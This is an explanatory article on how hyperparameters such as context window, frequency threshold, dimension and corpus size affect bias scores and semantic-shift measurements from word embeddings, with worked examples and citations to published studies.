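# How training choices change the bias and semantic shift measured with word embeddings

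## How word embeddings measure bias and semantic shift

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word. A program calculates the vector from the words that appear near that word in a large collection of text, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Linguists, sociologists and psychologists train embeddings on newspapers and digitised books from successive periods and compare the results. Some study whether a word's meaning has changed, and others study whether the words for a social group have moved closer to flattering or unflattering words.

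Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, measured how the connotations of *gay* and *homosexual* changed in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015. They trained separate models for each year, found the 500 words closest to each term, and averaged those words' scores in a lexicon that rates words from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Over the thirty years, the words around *gay* became more positive. The words around *homosexual* started out more negative and became slightly more negative. In 1986 the nearest neighbours of *homosexual* included *premarital*, *abortion* and *promiscuity*, and in 2015 they included *bestiality*, *pedophilia* and *infanticide*.

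American opinion was becoming less hostile to gay people, so something else probably moved the word *homosexual*. One possible cause is the newspaper's style rules. By 2013 the *Times* confined the word to references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, plus quotations and paraphrases, which left it mostly in medical passages and in other people's statements. It had also become rare, appearing in 208 paragraphs in 2014, compared with 3,669 for *gay*. News events affected the vectors too, such as the murder of the student Matthew Shepard in 1998 and the anti-gay laws in Uganda and Russia that the paper covered in 2014. Mendelsohn and colleagues' own choices could also have mattered, including how many words on each side of *homosexual* they counted as its context. Most of this fits their conclusion that the word itself has come to signal dehumanising attitudes, but it doesn't support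 a conclusion about what Americans think of gay people.

### From text to vectors

Every method starts from which words occur near each other. The researcher picks a context window, the number of words on each side of a word that count as its context, and the program pairs each word in the text with each of its neighbours in that window. With a window of 2, the sentence "the nurse said she would wait" pairs *said* with *the*, *nurse*, *she* and *would*.

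Raw counts favour words like *the*, which occur near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count that chance would give:

PMI(w, c) = log ( count(w, c) × N / ( count(w) × count(c) ) )

Here w is the word, c the context word and N the total number of pairs. Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 have *nurse* as the word and 20,000 have *she* as the context. By chance, the two would be paired about 20 times. If they are paired 80 times, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is the natural log of 4, about 1.39. Many words never occur together, which makes their PMI minus infinity, so researchers usually set all negative values to zero and call the result positive PMI, or PPMI.

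A PPMI table has a row for each word and a column for each context word, and most of its cells are zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra technique, compresses the table by finding its closest approximation with a chosen number of dimensions. Each word then has a few hundred numbers instead of tens of thousands.

Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), which the program word2vec made popular, learns short vectors without building a table of co-occurrence counts. Each word's vector starts as random numbers. For every real word-context pair, the program draws k contexts at random, then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of word vector and context vector grows for the real pair and shrinks for the random ones. GloVe does use a table of counts for the whole corpus. It fits the vectors so that their dot product, plus a constant for each of the two words,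 is close to the log of the pair's count, and it gives frequent pairs more weight.

These methods are more alike than their descriptions suggest. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) restates an earlier proof that SGNS, at its optimum, makes the product of the two vectors equal to PMI minus log k. SGNS therefore compresses a shifted PMI table, as SVD does, but with a different penalty for errors. With similar tuning options, none of the four methods was consistently better on tests of word similarity and analogy, and in many cases changing one setting helped more than changing the method or enlarging the corpus. Those tests compare vectors with human judgements of similarity and do not cover bias scores, so the finding may not apply to bias, but it is a good reason to look at the settings before the algorithm.

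All four methods produce static embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence. A word's senses therefore share that vector, and Mendelsohn and colleagues had to leave the singulars *mouse* and *flea* out of a list of vermin words because their other senses were more frequent. Language models from BERT (2018) onward compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Researchers still use static embeddings to study corpora, partly because they are easy to use and, as *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* points out, researchers can train them for different languages, periods and populations. A static model trained only on newspapers of the 1950s also contains nothing from later decades, which is hard to guarantee with a large pretrained model. Recent studies using static embeddings include *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar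 Transition* (2025), *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) and *Increasingly separate spheres?*, which follows the word *women* year by year through China's *People's Daily* from 1990 to 2023.

### The settings

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training. The most discussed is the context window. Historical studies tend to use a window of 3 to 10 words. *Word Embeddings Track Social Group Changes Across 70 Years in China* (Ma, Peng and Zhu, 2025) uses 3, *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) uses 4, and Mendelsohn and colleagues use 10.

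Two studies can report the same window size and still measure rather different contexts, because word2vec and GloVe both give nearer words more weight but reduce that weight with distance at different rates. Levy and colleagues explain that word2vec with a window of 5 weights words by 5/5, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 as distance increases. GloVe divides by distance, so a word three places away counts as a third of an occurrence. With a window of 10, the adjacent word therefore supplies about 18 per cent of the weight on its side in word2vec and about 34 per cent in GloVe.

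The frequency threshold is the minimum number of occurrences a word needs to stay in the vocabulary. Ma and colleagues keep words that appear more than 10 times in the *People's Daily*. Researchers can also make a stricter cut after training. When Hamilton and colleagues looked for the words that had changed most, they considered only those that made up more than one in 100,000 words of the text in both decades. In word2vec, a threshold set before training also affects the words that remain, because the program deletes rare words before it forms the windows, so words that stood further apart become neighbours.

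Subsampling similarly removes occurrences of very frequent words, each with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a small constant, often 0.00001. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences, so the window again covers a longer stretch of the original text than its set size.

The dimension is how many numbers each vector contains. Hamilton and colleagues use 300, as do Ma and colleagues. Gensim, the Python library used in the *New York Times* study, defaults to 100 dimensions, a window of 5 and a threshold of 5, and many published models probably keep defaults like these. SGNS also has settings for the number of random contexts per real pair, commonly 5 to 15, and for an exponent, usually 0.75, that makes rare words more likely to be drawn as random contexts.

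Before training, researchers also choose how to prepare the text and how to divide it into time slices. Preparation can include converting the text to lower case, removing numbers and punctuation, or reducing *nurses* to *nurse*. Researchers then train a separate model on each time slice. Studies use slices of a year, three years or a decade.

### Scores for bias

Nearly every measure in this field rests on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

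cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

A bias score is a difference of cosines. It takes a word's average similarity to one group's words and subtracts its average similarity to another's. Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show it. Let *she* be (3, 4), *he* be (4, 3) and *nurse* be (0, 2), with lengths 5, 5 and 2:

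- cos(*nurse*, *she*) = (0×3 + 2×4) / (2×5) = 0.8
- cos(*nurse*, *he*) = (0×4 + 2×3) / (2×5) = 0.6
- bias score of *nurse* = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, towards *she*

By the same arithmetic, *engineer* at (2, 0) scores −0.2. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) uses distances instead of the cosines in this example. The choice matters little, because the squared distance between vectors of length one equals 2 minus twice their cosine. The paper also reports that its measure correlates highly with the alternatives.

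Another method measures bias along an axis. Subtracting *he* from *she* gives a vector that points from male to female, and its cosine with *nurse* is 0.71 in the same layout where the difference of cosines was 0.2. The axis method gives a larger number because it in effect divides that difference by the distance between *she* and *he* (after scaling both to length one), and those two words lie close together, as they usually do in real embeddings. Sizes of bias from the two methods are therefore not comparable. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes the same procedure for prejudice, with an axis that runs from words like *bad* and *hate* to words like *good* and *love*.

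Direct bias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016, measures how strongly the words in a vocabulary are associated with gender, regardless of which gender. It is the average absolute cosine between the gender axis and a list of words that should be neutral, such as occupations. (The full definition raises each absolute cosine to a power that sets how strict the measure is.) For *nurse* and *engineer*, the direct bias is 0.71, although their signed cosines average to zero.

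The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, compares two lists of target words, X and Y, with two lists of attribute words, A and B. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) gives the example of mathematics words against arts words, with male and female words as the attributes. Write s(w) for the bias score of a word w, its mean cosine with A minus its mean cosine with B. The effect size is

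d = ( mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ) / ( standard deviation of s over X and Y together )

The effect size d lies between −2 and 2. For lists of equal length, it reaches one of these limits when every word in X has one score and every word in Y has another, because the standard deviation is then half the gap between the two scores. Any variation within the lists brings d closer to zero. The 2018 paper uses the sample standard deviation, which keeps the maximum slightly below 2. A positive d means that X is associated with A and Y with B, and a negative d means the reverse.

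Because d is divided by the standard deviation of the scores, it reflects how consistently the two lists differ rather than how much. If *nurse* scores 0.20 and *librarian* 0.10, while *engineer* scores −0.20 and *mechanic* −0.10, d is 1.64. It is still 1.64 if all four scores are divided by ten, even though the words then barely lean either way. A rise in WEAT between two decades can therefore come from a wider gap between the lists or just from less variation within each list.

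WEAT comes with a permutation test, which randomly redivides the target words many times and counts how often the redivided lists give a stronger result than the real ones. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that this test can confirm a stereotype but cannot show that none exists. The test shuffles words within a single trained model, so a small p-value is no evidence that a second model trained on the same text would give a similar result.

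### Semantic shift and alignment

Semantic shift is change over time in how a word is used. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds. One is slow drift in a word's core meaning, as when *gay* moved from "carefree" to "homosexual". The other is a cultural shift in what people associate with a word, as when *Syria* drew closer to *war*. The usual measure of both is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the word's vectors from two time slices.

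The cosine distance between a word's old and new vectors is meaningless if the vectors are taken directly from two separately trained models. Training determines the angles between word vectors but not the orientation of the whole set. Rotating the toy example by 90 degrees moves *nurse* from (0, 2) to (−2, 0), *she* to (−4, 3) and *he* to (−3, 4). The cosine between *nurse* and *she* is still 0.8, and between *nurse* and *he* still 0.6, and nothing about the language has changed. But the old and new vectors for *nurse* are at right angles, so the cosine distance between them is 1, which looks like a complete change of meaning.

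Alignment removes the rotation. The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes, which Hamilton and colleagues use, takes the words that both slices share and looks for the rotation R that brings the earlier vectors as close as possible to the later ones:

R = the matrix Q that minimises ‖Q W₁ − W₂‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

W₁ and W₂ hold the vectors from the two slices, one column per word. The condition on Q allows rotation and reflection but not stretching, which preserves all the angles between vectors in the earlier slice. The exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the SVD W₂W₁ᵀ = UΣVᵀ. A word's shift is the distance that remains between its two vectors after alignment. Hamilton and colleagues aligned decades of English, French, German and Chinese text this way, then proposed laws relating a word's rate of change to its frequency and number of senses.

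The rotation is chosen to fit the whole vocabulary as closely as possible, so a word's shift is always relative to the other words, and the two sets of vectors never match perfectly. Because distance cannot be negative, random error in either model mostly increases the measured shift, and even a word whose use has not changed will show some. The raw shift therefore means little without a baseline.

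Researchers can compare periods without a separate alignment step. PPMI tables do not need one, since each column stands for the same context word in every period. Mendelsohn and colleagues trained one model on the whole corpus and started each year's training from its vectors, which keeps the vectors for different years roughly aligned. A bias score computed within each time slice needs no alignment because it uses only the angles between words in that slice, which rotation does not change. Ma and colleagues could therefore report, without aligning the two decades, that the average positivity of the traits most associated with women in the *People's Daily* fell from 1.70 in the 1960s to −0.57 in the 1970s.

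### Text, settings and chance

A score can differ between two models because the text differs, because the settings differ, or because of chance.

SGNS draws its starting vectors and its false contexts at random, and word2vec also randomly chooses the window size for each word and which common words to drop. Kutuzov and colleagues note that separate runs on the same data give entirely different numbers but *roughly* the same similarities between words. How much this randomness affects a measurement of bias or semantic shift depends on how closely the runs agree on the similarities between the words being measured. This is easy to check by changing the random seed, the number that fixes these random choices. Mendelsohn and colleagues averaged ten models for each year.

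Training settings can affect measured change over time even when they are held constant across slices, as in most studies, because the same setting can act differently on different amounts of text. Ma and colleagues report that the *People's Daily* supplies a steady 10 million or so words a year, while the Chinese part of Google Books ranges from about 100 thousand to 100 million. In Google Books, a threshold of 10 occurrences would exclude words rarer than one in ten thousand in the smallest years and one in ten million in the largest. The vocabulary would change with the size of the corpus, and so would the neighbours of the remaining words.

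Embeddings trained on text from different periods can differ because society changed, but also because the mix of texts or the events they report changed. Scientific terms dominated Hamilton and colleagues' list of the English words that changed most in Google Books between the 1900s and the 1990s, because the mix of books had changed. When they switched to fiction, *romance* and *special* were among the words that had changed, because of advertisements on book covers. Garg and colleagues found that Islam became more associated with words for terrorism in the *New York Times* after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after September 11. Reporting on those attacks would have produced some of this rise even if the newspaper's attitude towards Muslims had not changed.

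A real change in the language can have more than one explanation. In a thesis on American literature, Zhu (2025) looked at words for stupidity, which move closer to words for men in historical embeddings over the twentieth century. The obvious explanation is that writers came to think less of men's intelligence, but Zhu suggests that the words may have moved only because prose became harsher in tone. Retraining the models with different seeds and settings could not show which explanation is right, because the vectors would be the same under both.

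## What the mathematics predicts about window, threshold and dimension

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the link between SGNS and PMI by considering one word-context pair at a time. Let x be the dot product of the word's vector and the context's vector. Over the whole corpus, the pair contributes this amount to the total that training maximises:

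count(w, c) × log σ(x) + k × ( count(w) × count(c) / N ) × log σ(−x)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts x into the model's estimate of the probability that the pair is real. The bracket holds the number of pairings that chance would give, and k is the number of random contexts per real pair. Setting the derivative to zero gives

count(w, c) × σ(−x) = k × ( count(w) × count(c) / N ) × σ(x)

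and since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals eˣ, the solution is

x = log ( count(w, c) × N / ( count(w) × count(c) ) ) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

In the earlier example, *nurse* and *she* formed 80 pairs where chance would give 20. With k = 5, the program draws that pair at random about 100 times, so x settles at log(80/100), or −0.22, which equals the PMI of 1.39 minus log 5.

The solution depends only on the counts and k, so any setting that changes the counts changes the vectors. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general form of the solution, with one weight for real pairs and another for random ones. Subsampling, distance weighting and the choice of random contexts all affect those weights, so changing these settings amounts to editing the table of counts before training.

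The solution is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every pair's x to vary independently, and Karkada and colleagues point out that real models never have that many. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary from English Wikipedia had 189,533 words, which form about 36 billion pairs. A 500-dimensional model has to reproduce x for every pair from about 190 million numbers. With k at 1, the SGNS objective ended 29 per cent away from its best possible value at 500 dimensions and 7 per cent away at 1,000.

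The proof also concerns the product of a word vector and a context vector, whereas bias scores use cosines between two word vectors. *Nurse* and *she* get a high cosine if they occur near the same words, even if never near each other. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) cites a case where *king* − *man* + *woman* still gives roughly *queen* after researchers remove all the word pairs in that relation from the corpus. GloVe is a partial exception, because its designers proposed adding each word's context vector to its word vector. Levy and colleagues show that cosines between these sums mix shared contexts with direct co-occurrence, so a GloVe bias score for *nurse* partly reflects how often *nurse* appears near *she*.

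### Context window

In the sentence "she told the young nurse that he was late", a window of 2 around *nurse* covers *the*, *young*, *that* and *he*, so the only pronoun it includes is masculine. A window of 4 also includes *she*.

Now suppose the researcher deletes *the*, *that* and *was* as stop words (very common words with little meaning of their own). *She* moves from distance 4 to distance 3, and *he* from 2 to 1, so a window of 3 now includes *she*. Word2vec's frequency threshold also widens windows by removing words. If an old newspaper contains more misprints than a recent one, and they fall below the threshold, the old newspaper's windows will cover more of the original text at the same setting.

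Word2vec's distance weights come from the random window width it draws for each word, between 1 and the maximum L, with every width equally likely. A neighbour at distance m counts only if the width is at least m, which happens with probability (L − m + 1) / L. GloVe's weight is 1/m whatever the maximum. The weights of the two pronouns as contexts of *nurse* are then:

| Text | Window | *he*, word2vec | *she*, word2vec | *he*, GloVe | *she*, GloVe |
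|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Full sentence | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Full sentence | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Stop words deleted | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

In GloVe, a larger window adds distant words without changing the weights of nearer ones. In word2vec, it also makes the weights within the window more equal, so going from 4 to 10 is a bigger change than in GloVe. Deleting stop words shifts the balance between *she* and *he* in opposite directions in the two models. At a window of 4, the weight of *she* relative to *he* rises from a third to a half in word2vec and falls from a half to a third in GloVe.

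Sentence length also matters, because many programs stop the window at the end of the sentence. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (Lison and Kutuzov, 2017) used film subtitles averaging 7.3 words a sentence and news text averaging 21.7. In a seven-word sentence, a window of 10 words on each side holds six context words instead of 20. If sentences get shorter over a century, the effective window shrinks too.

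Small windows give similar vectors to words of the same type because grammar largely determines which words stand next to a noun. *Nurse*, *doctor* and *teacher* can all follow *the young* and precede *said*, so they share their closest neighbours, while *hospital* does not fit in that position. Ten words away, grammar has little influence and the topic of the passage matters more. *Nurse* and *hospital* share contexts such as *patient* and *ward* at that distance, so a large window gives them similar vectors. Lison and Kutuzov call the vectors from narrow windows functional and those from wide windows topical.

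*She* and *he* fill the same grammatical positions, so a small window should separate them mainly by the verbs and adjectives beside them, and a large one by the topics of the passages where women and men appear. Measured semantic shift should respond more strongly to news events when the window is large. The algebra doesn't determine whether the bias score of *nurse* will rise or fall as the window grows, because that depends on what people wrote. Finding out requires retraining on the same text with different window sizes.

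### Rare contexts and the frequency threshold

PMI is known to overstate the associations of rare words. Suppose a misprint occurs once in the corpus, beside *nurse*. With an unweighted window of 2, it forms four pairs, one of them with *nurse*. In the example, where 1,000 of the million pairs include *nurse*, the misprint's PMI with *nurse* is log(1 × 1,000,000 / (1,000 × 4)), or 5.5. The PMI of *she* with *nurse*, based on 80 pairs, is 1.39.

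A frequency threshold of T, which removes contexts that occur fewer than T times, limits the PMI of a single accidental pairing to at most log(250/T). This limit is 3.2 at a threshold of 10 and 0.9 at a threshold of 100. In this example, the threshold would have to reach 63 before a single accidental pairing had a lower PMI than *she*. A threshold that high would also remove rare words that really are associated with nurses, such as technical terms.

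Context distribution smoothing, the exponent of 0.75 that word2vec applies to counts when it draws random contexts, reduces the same problem without deleting anything. Levy and colleagues build it into PMI by replacing the context's probability with

P₀.₇₅(c) = count(c)^0.75 / Σ count(c′)^0.75

*She* is 5,000 times as frequent as the misprint, but after smoothing it is only about 595 times as likely to be drawn. Smoothing cuts the misprint's lead over *she* from 4.1 to 2.0. In Levy and colleagues' similarity and analogy tests, smoothing improved PPMI-based results by more than 3 points per task on average.

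Choosing a frequency threshold for comparisons over time involves a trade-off. The chance error in a PMI value is roughly 1/√count(w, c), so the value of 1.39 for *nurse* and *she* has an error of about 0.11, which would rise to about 0.35 with a tenth of the text. A threshold set as a number of occurrences excludes equally ill-measured words from every time slice, but the vocabulary then grows with the corpus. A threshold set as a share of the text keeps the vocabulary more stable but admits words with noisier PMI values in the smaller slices. Measurements are needed to determine which threshold distorts a bias score less.

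### Dimension

A model with too few dimensions to reproduce every PMI value keeps only some of the patterns in those values. Karkada and colleagues worked out which ones for a simplified version of word2vec that behaves much like the original, scoring 65 per cent on a standard analogy test compared with the original's 68 per cent. The simplified model learns independent directions one at a time, strongest first, until it has used all its dimensions. In a 200-dimensional model of Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, and the hundredth had no obvious meaning. On this account, going from 50 dimensions to 300 keeps the first 50 directions and adds 250 weaker ones.

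The extra directions also change the scale of the cosines, and random vectors show why. Rotate two random vectors of length one so that the second lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has a standard deviation of √(1/d). For a roughly normal distribution, the mean absolute value is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, which gives

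mean |cos| ≈ √( 2 / (πd) )

The mean absolute cosine between two random vectors is 0.113 at 50 dimensions and 0.046 at 300. Direct bias is also a mean absolute cosine, so a model made of random numbers, with no bias in it, would have a direct bias of 0.113 or 0.046 depending only on its dimension.

Raw bias scores can shrink in the same way as dimensions are added. This need not change the ranking of occupations, the WEAT effect size or a correlation with an outside series, because multiplying every score by the same factor, such as 0.4, leaves all three unchanged. Standardising the scores removes their scale but not their random variation. In a model of random vectors with eight words in each target list, effect sizes would still have a standard deviation of about 0.5 at either 50 or 300 dimensions.

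Trained vectors do not fully follow the formula, partly because they do not point in all directions. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that SGNS word vectors occupy a cone, and that how narrow it is depends on the ratio of real to random pairs. Elekes, Schäler and Böhm (2017), in *On the Various Semantics of Similarity in Word Embedding Models*, likewise found few negative cosines in a skip-gram model, and higher values overall than in GloVe. If a share *a* of every vector's squared length lies along one common direction, each cosine becomes *a* plus (1 − *a*) times the cosine of what remains. Subtracting one cosine from another removes the added *a* but leaves the factor 1 − *a*. If *a* is 0.2, every bias score is 20 per cent smaller, and changing *k* could produce that reduction without altering the order of the words.

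The directions also differ in strength. If the variance along them falls off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the spread of the cosines matches that of random vectors with about 12 dimensions when the model has 50, and about 24 when it has 300. Mean absolute cosine would then fall by about 30 per cent from 50 to 300 dimensions, compared with 59 per cent under the formula. The real fall depends on the corpus, so researchers have to measure it.

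The amount of text also affects the scale of cosine similarities, which complicates historical work. Elekes and colleagues trained models on different fractions of a billion-word corpus and found that cosines bunched together more tightly as the corpus grew. After they rescaled the distributions to the same mean and spread, the shapes were statistically indistinguishable. This favours standardised scores over raw ones when time slices differ in size, though individual words may still change position within the distribution. *Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons* (Tessari, Yao and Hogan, 2024) proposes replacing cosine similarity with a measure designed to be insensitive to dimension.

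More dimensions bring more noise along with more detail. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, treat an observed PMI table as a true table plus random error with standard deviation σ. They score a model by how far its dot products between words differ from those of an ideal model. In their simplest case, which gives every retained direction equal weight, the expected error satisfies

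error² ≤ (r − d) + 2σ²(V − r) × ( 1/λ₁² + … + 1/λ_d² )

Here r is the number of dimensions in the true table, d the number in the model (at most r), V the size of the vocabulary and λᵢ the strength of the i-th direction. Adding a dimension lowers the first term by 1 and raises the second by 2σ²(V − r)/λ², so it helps only while its λ exceeds σ√(2(V − r)). Noisier counts raise this cut-off, so a year of text should support fewer dimensions than a decade, but researchers usually use the same number for every slice. They could check this with Yin and Shen's method of estimating σ, which splits a corpus in half and compares the two tables.

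On one benchmark corpus, the full method put the best dimension at 129 for skip-gram and 719 for GloVe. For skip-gram, anything from 67 to 218 was nearly as good, and even 10,000 dimensions kept 80 to 90 per cent of the best performance on tests of analogy and relatedness. This suggests that 300 dimensions is a reasonable default, but the evidence is weaker for rare words, because the theory assumes equal error in every cell of the table and PMI errors are largest for rare pairs. A test that averages over many word pairs might also miss damage to a few of them.

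The gender axis should have its own optimal number of dimensions. Karkada and colleagues examined differences between paired words, such as *man* minus *woman*, and found that a few strong directions carried most of what the pairs in a category shared. As the number of dimensions increased, the shared part first grew relative to the noise, then shrank. An axis averaged over many pairs should be more reliable than *she* minus *he* alone, because averaging cancels some of the noise. No formula gives the best dimension for a particular word list.

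### The amount of text

Suppose a word's use does not change between two periods, so its context words come from the same probability distribution, p₁, p₂ and so on, in both. A researcher collects n context words from each period and compares the two lists of counts.

Each count is npᵢ on average. Because the samples are independent, the expected dot product of the two lists is n²S, where S is the sum of the squared probabilities. The dot product of a list with itself is larger, since each count also has a variance of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and these variances add up to n(1 − S). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the approximate cosine:

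cos ≈ n²S / ( n²S + n(1 − S) ) = 1 / ( 1 + (1 − S)/(nS) )

S describes how concentrated the contexts are. A hundred equally likely contexts give S = 0.01, for which the expected cosine distance is about 0.50 at n = 100, 0.09 at n = 1,000 and 0.01 at n = 10,000, so a rare word can appear to have changed drastically when its use has not changed.

Short time slices have the same effect. The *People's Daily* supplies 10 million words a year. A word that makes up one in 100,000 of them occurs 100 times and, with an unweighted window of 2, has 400 context words. At S = 0.01, if the word's use does not change, the expected distance is 0.20 between two years and 0.02 between two decades. In the *New York Times* of 2014, *gay* appeared in about 18 times as many paragraphs as *homosexual*. By the same arithmetic, if each paragraph used the word once and S were equal for both words, chance alone would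 move *homosexual* about 17 times as far as *gay*.

The expected distance depends on the sizes of both slices. With 100 context words in one slice and 10,000 in the other, it is 0.29, which lies between the values for two small slices and two large ones. In a corpus that grows steadily, language would therefore appear to change more and more slowly.

Window size also affects the expected distance, because a wider window collects more context words per occurrence. A word with 25 occurrences has 100 context words at a window of 2 and 500 at a window of 10, and the expected distance falls from 0.50 to 0.17 if S stays the same. The actual drop is smaller, because words from one passage are not independent draws. For the same reason, all the distances above are probably too low for real text, where a single long article can contain many of a word's occurrences.

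Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, proved that for any vectors of length one, not only those built from counts, the expected cosine distance between two independent samples equals the sum of the variances of their coordinates. They also proved that for count vectors this distance falls as n grows and, under reasonable conditions, rises with the number of senses a word has. The formula for the cosine shows why. If a word has two equally common senses that share no contexts, S is half what it would be for one sense, so the word needs about twice as much text to reach the same distance. Rare words and words with many senses would therefore seem to change faster even if the language did not change, which is the pattern in the laws that Hamilton and colleagues proposed.

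Bias scores also get noisier with less text, but their errors can be positive or negative, so averaging over many words or years reduces the error. Averaging does not remove the upward error in semantic shift.

### Rare words in few dimensions

Reducing vectors to a few hundred dimensions distorts rare words more than common ones, though for different reasons in SVD and SGNS. SVD keeps the directions that account for most of the table, which are patterns many words share. Each word's row is the sum of a part along those directions, which SVD keeps, and a part it discards. If the squared length of the discarded part is q times that of the kept part, the cosine between the original and compressed rows is 1/√(1 + q).

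A frequent word has many non-zero cells in a pattern that resembles those of similar words, so q is small. At q = 0.25, the distance is 0.11. A rare word has a few large values, some of them accidental, in columns where few other words have non-zero values. Its q is therefore larger, and at q = 3 the distance is 0.50. Dubossarsky and colleagues observed this difference between frequent and rare words when they reduced PPMI vectors to 300 dimensions.

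SGNS gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs. With k = 5, the pair *nurse* and *she* enters the training objective about 180 times, 80 as a real pair and 100 as a random one. *Nurse* and the misprint enter it about once. When there are too few dimensions to fit both pairs' values, most of the error falls on the pair with the misprint. All of a rare word's pairs have similarly little weight.

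If compression distorts a word in the same way in both periods, its two vectors can still match and show no shift. SVD may also help by discarding some of the accidental values. But a rare word has only a short vector after compression, and because cosine ignores length, any noise left in it counts for more. The mathematics does not establish which effect is larger. Dubossarsky and colleagues tested this on random samples from a single year, where the link between rarity and apparent change was weak in PPMI vectors and strong again after SVD. Their proof about frequency covers only count vectors, so experiments are also needed to measure the size of the effect in SGNS.

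## Experiments that retrain one corpus under different settings

To measure the effect of a setting, researchers train several models on the same text, changing only that setting, and compute the same score from each. Any difference between the scores comes from the setting or from chance, so researchers need several runs per setting to tell the two apart.

Most experiments change one setting at a time and hold the others fixed. This keeps the number of models small but misses interactions between settings, such as a window size that helps at 50 dimensions but hurts at 450. A full grid tests every combination but requires many more models. Five window sizes and five dimension settings make 25 combinations, and training each one ten times produces 250 models.

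### Levels and ranks

In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) trained skip-gram models of different dimensions on a sample of 23,000 Wikipedia articles. They scored each profession in a list by its cosine with a gender axis, the main direction shared by differences such as *man* minus *woman* and *he* minus *she*. They also computed direct bias for the whole list.

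Direct bias fell towards zero as the number of dimensions rose. The average absolute cosine between 1,000 random pairs of words also fell, so Mirzaev and colleagues attribute the decline to cosines being smaller in spaces with more dimensions, as they are for random vectors. If this explanation is right, a model with more dimensions gets a lower score without being any less biased.

The ranking of the professions was more stable. Mirzaev and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.8 means that two rankings match on 90 per cent of pairs. The rankings of which professions were most associated with women or men differed among models with few dimensions, but were much more similar among models with 128 dimensions or more.

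In this experiment, the order of the professions by bias was fairly stable from 128 dimensions up, but the value of direct bias never stabilized. A researcher could therefore report that *nurse* leans further towards women than *commander* does, but a figure for the average bias of professions means little without the dimension used.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direct bias of 0.08 for 327 professions in a model of Google News and concluded that the model was biased. That model has 300 dimensions, at which random vectors would score 0.046. Trained vectors have larger cosines than random ones, so the right baseline is probably higher. A researcher could find it by computing the same average in the same model for axes that have nothing to do with gender, such as *table* minus *river*. The 0.08 alone doesn't show that the professions are biased in Google News, although the kinds of words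 at each end of the axis suggest that they are.

The ranking of corpora by bias may change even when the ranking of professions is stable. Mirzaev and colleagues also computed direct bias for published GloVe vectors, and found that Twitter and Wikipedia swapped ranks as the dimension changed. This result is more worrying because studies of social change also rank corpora, using text from different decades. The evidence is also weaker, because only one released model was used for each corpus and dimension. A second training run might not reproduce the swap, and two corpora with nearly equal scores can easily change places.

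The gap between two corpora can also depend on the word lists. Mirzaev and colleagues trained 200-dimensional GloVe models on comments from Reddit forums, then repeatedly resampled the gender words and the neutral words. The politics forum at first looked more biased than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation between samples of words (p > 0.5). The programming forum still scored higher than the politics forum (p < 0.001). Changing the words affected direct bias less than changing the dimension did, but the choice of words can still affect a comparison between models of the same dimension.

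Some bias scores change when the vectors are rescaled, even without retraining. *Unpacking Bias* (Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez, 2024) scaled every vector in a published 300-dimensional GloVe model to length one, which leaves the angles between them unchanged. WEAT's effect size stayed at 0.6556, but the distance measure used by Garg and colleagues fell from 0.1832 to 0.0252 because it depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their angles. Two studies using the same text, settings and formula could therefore report scores that differ by a factor of seven if only one of them rescales its vectors.

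### Dimension and the WEAT score

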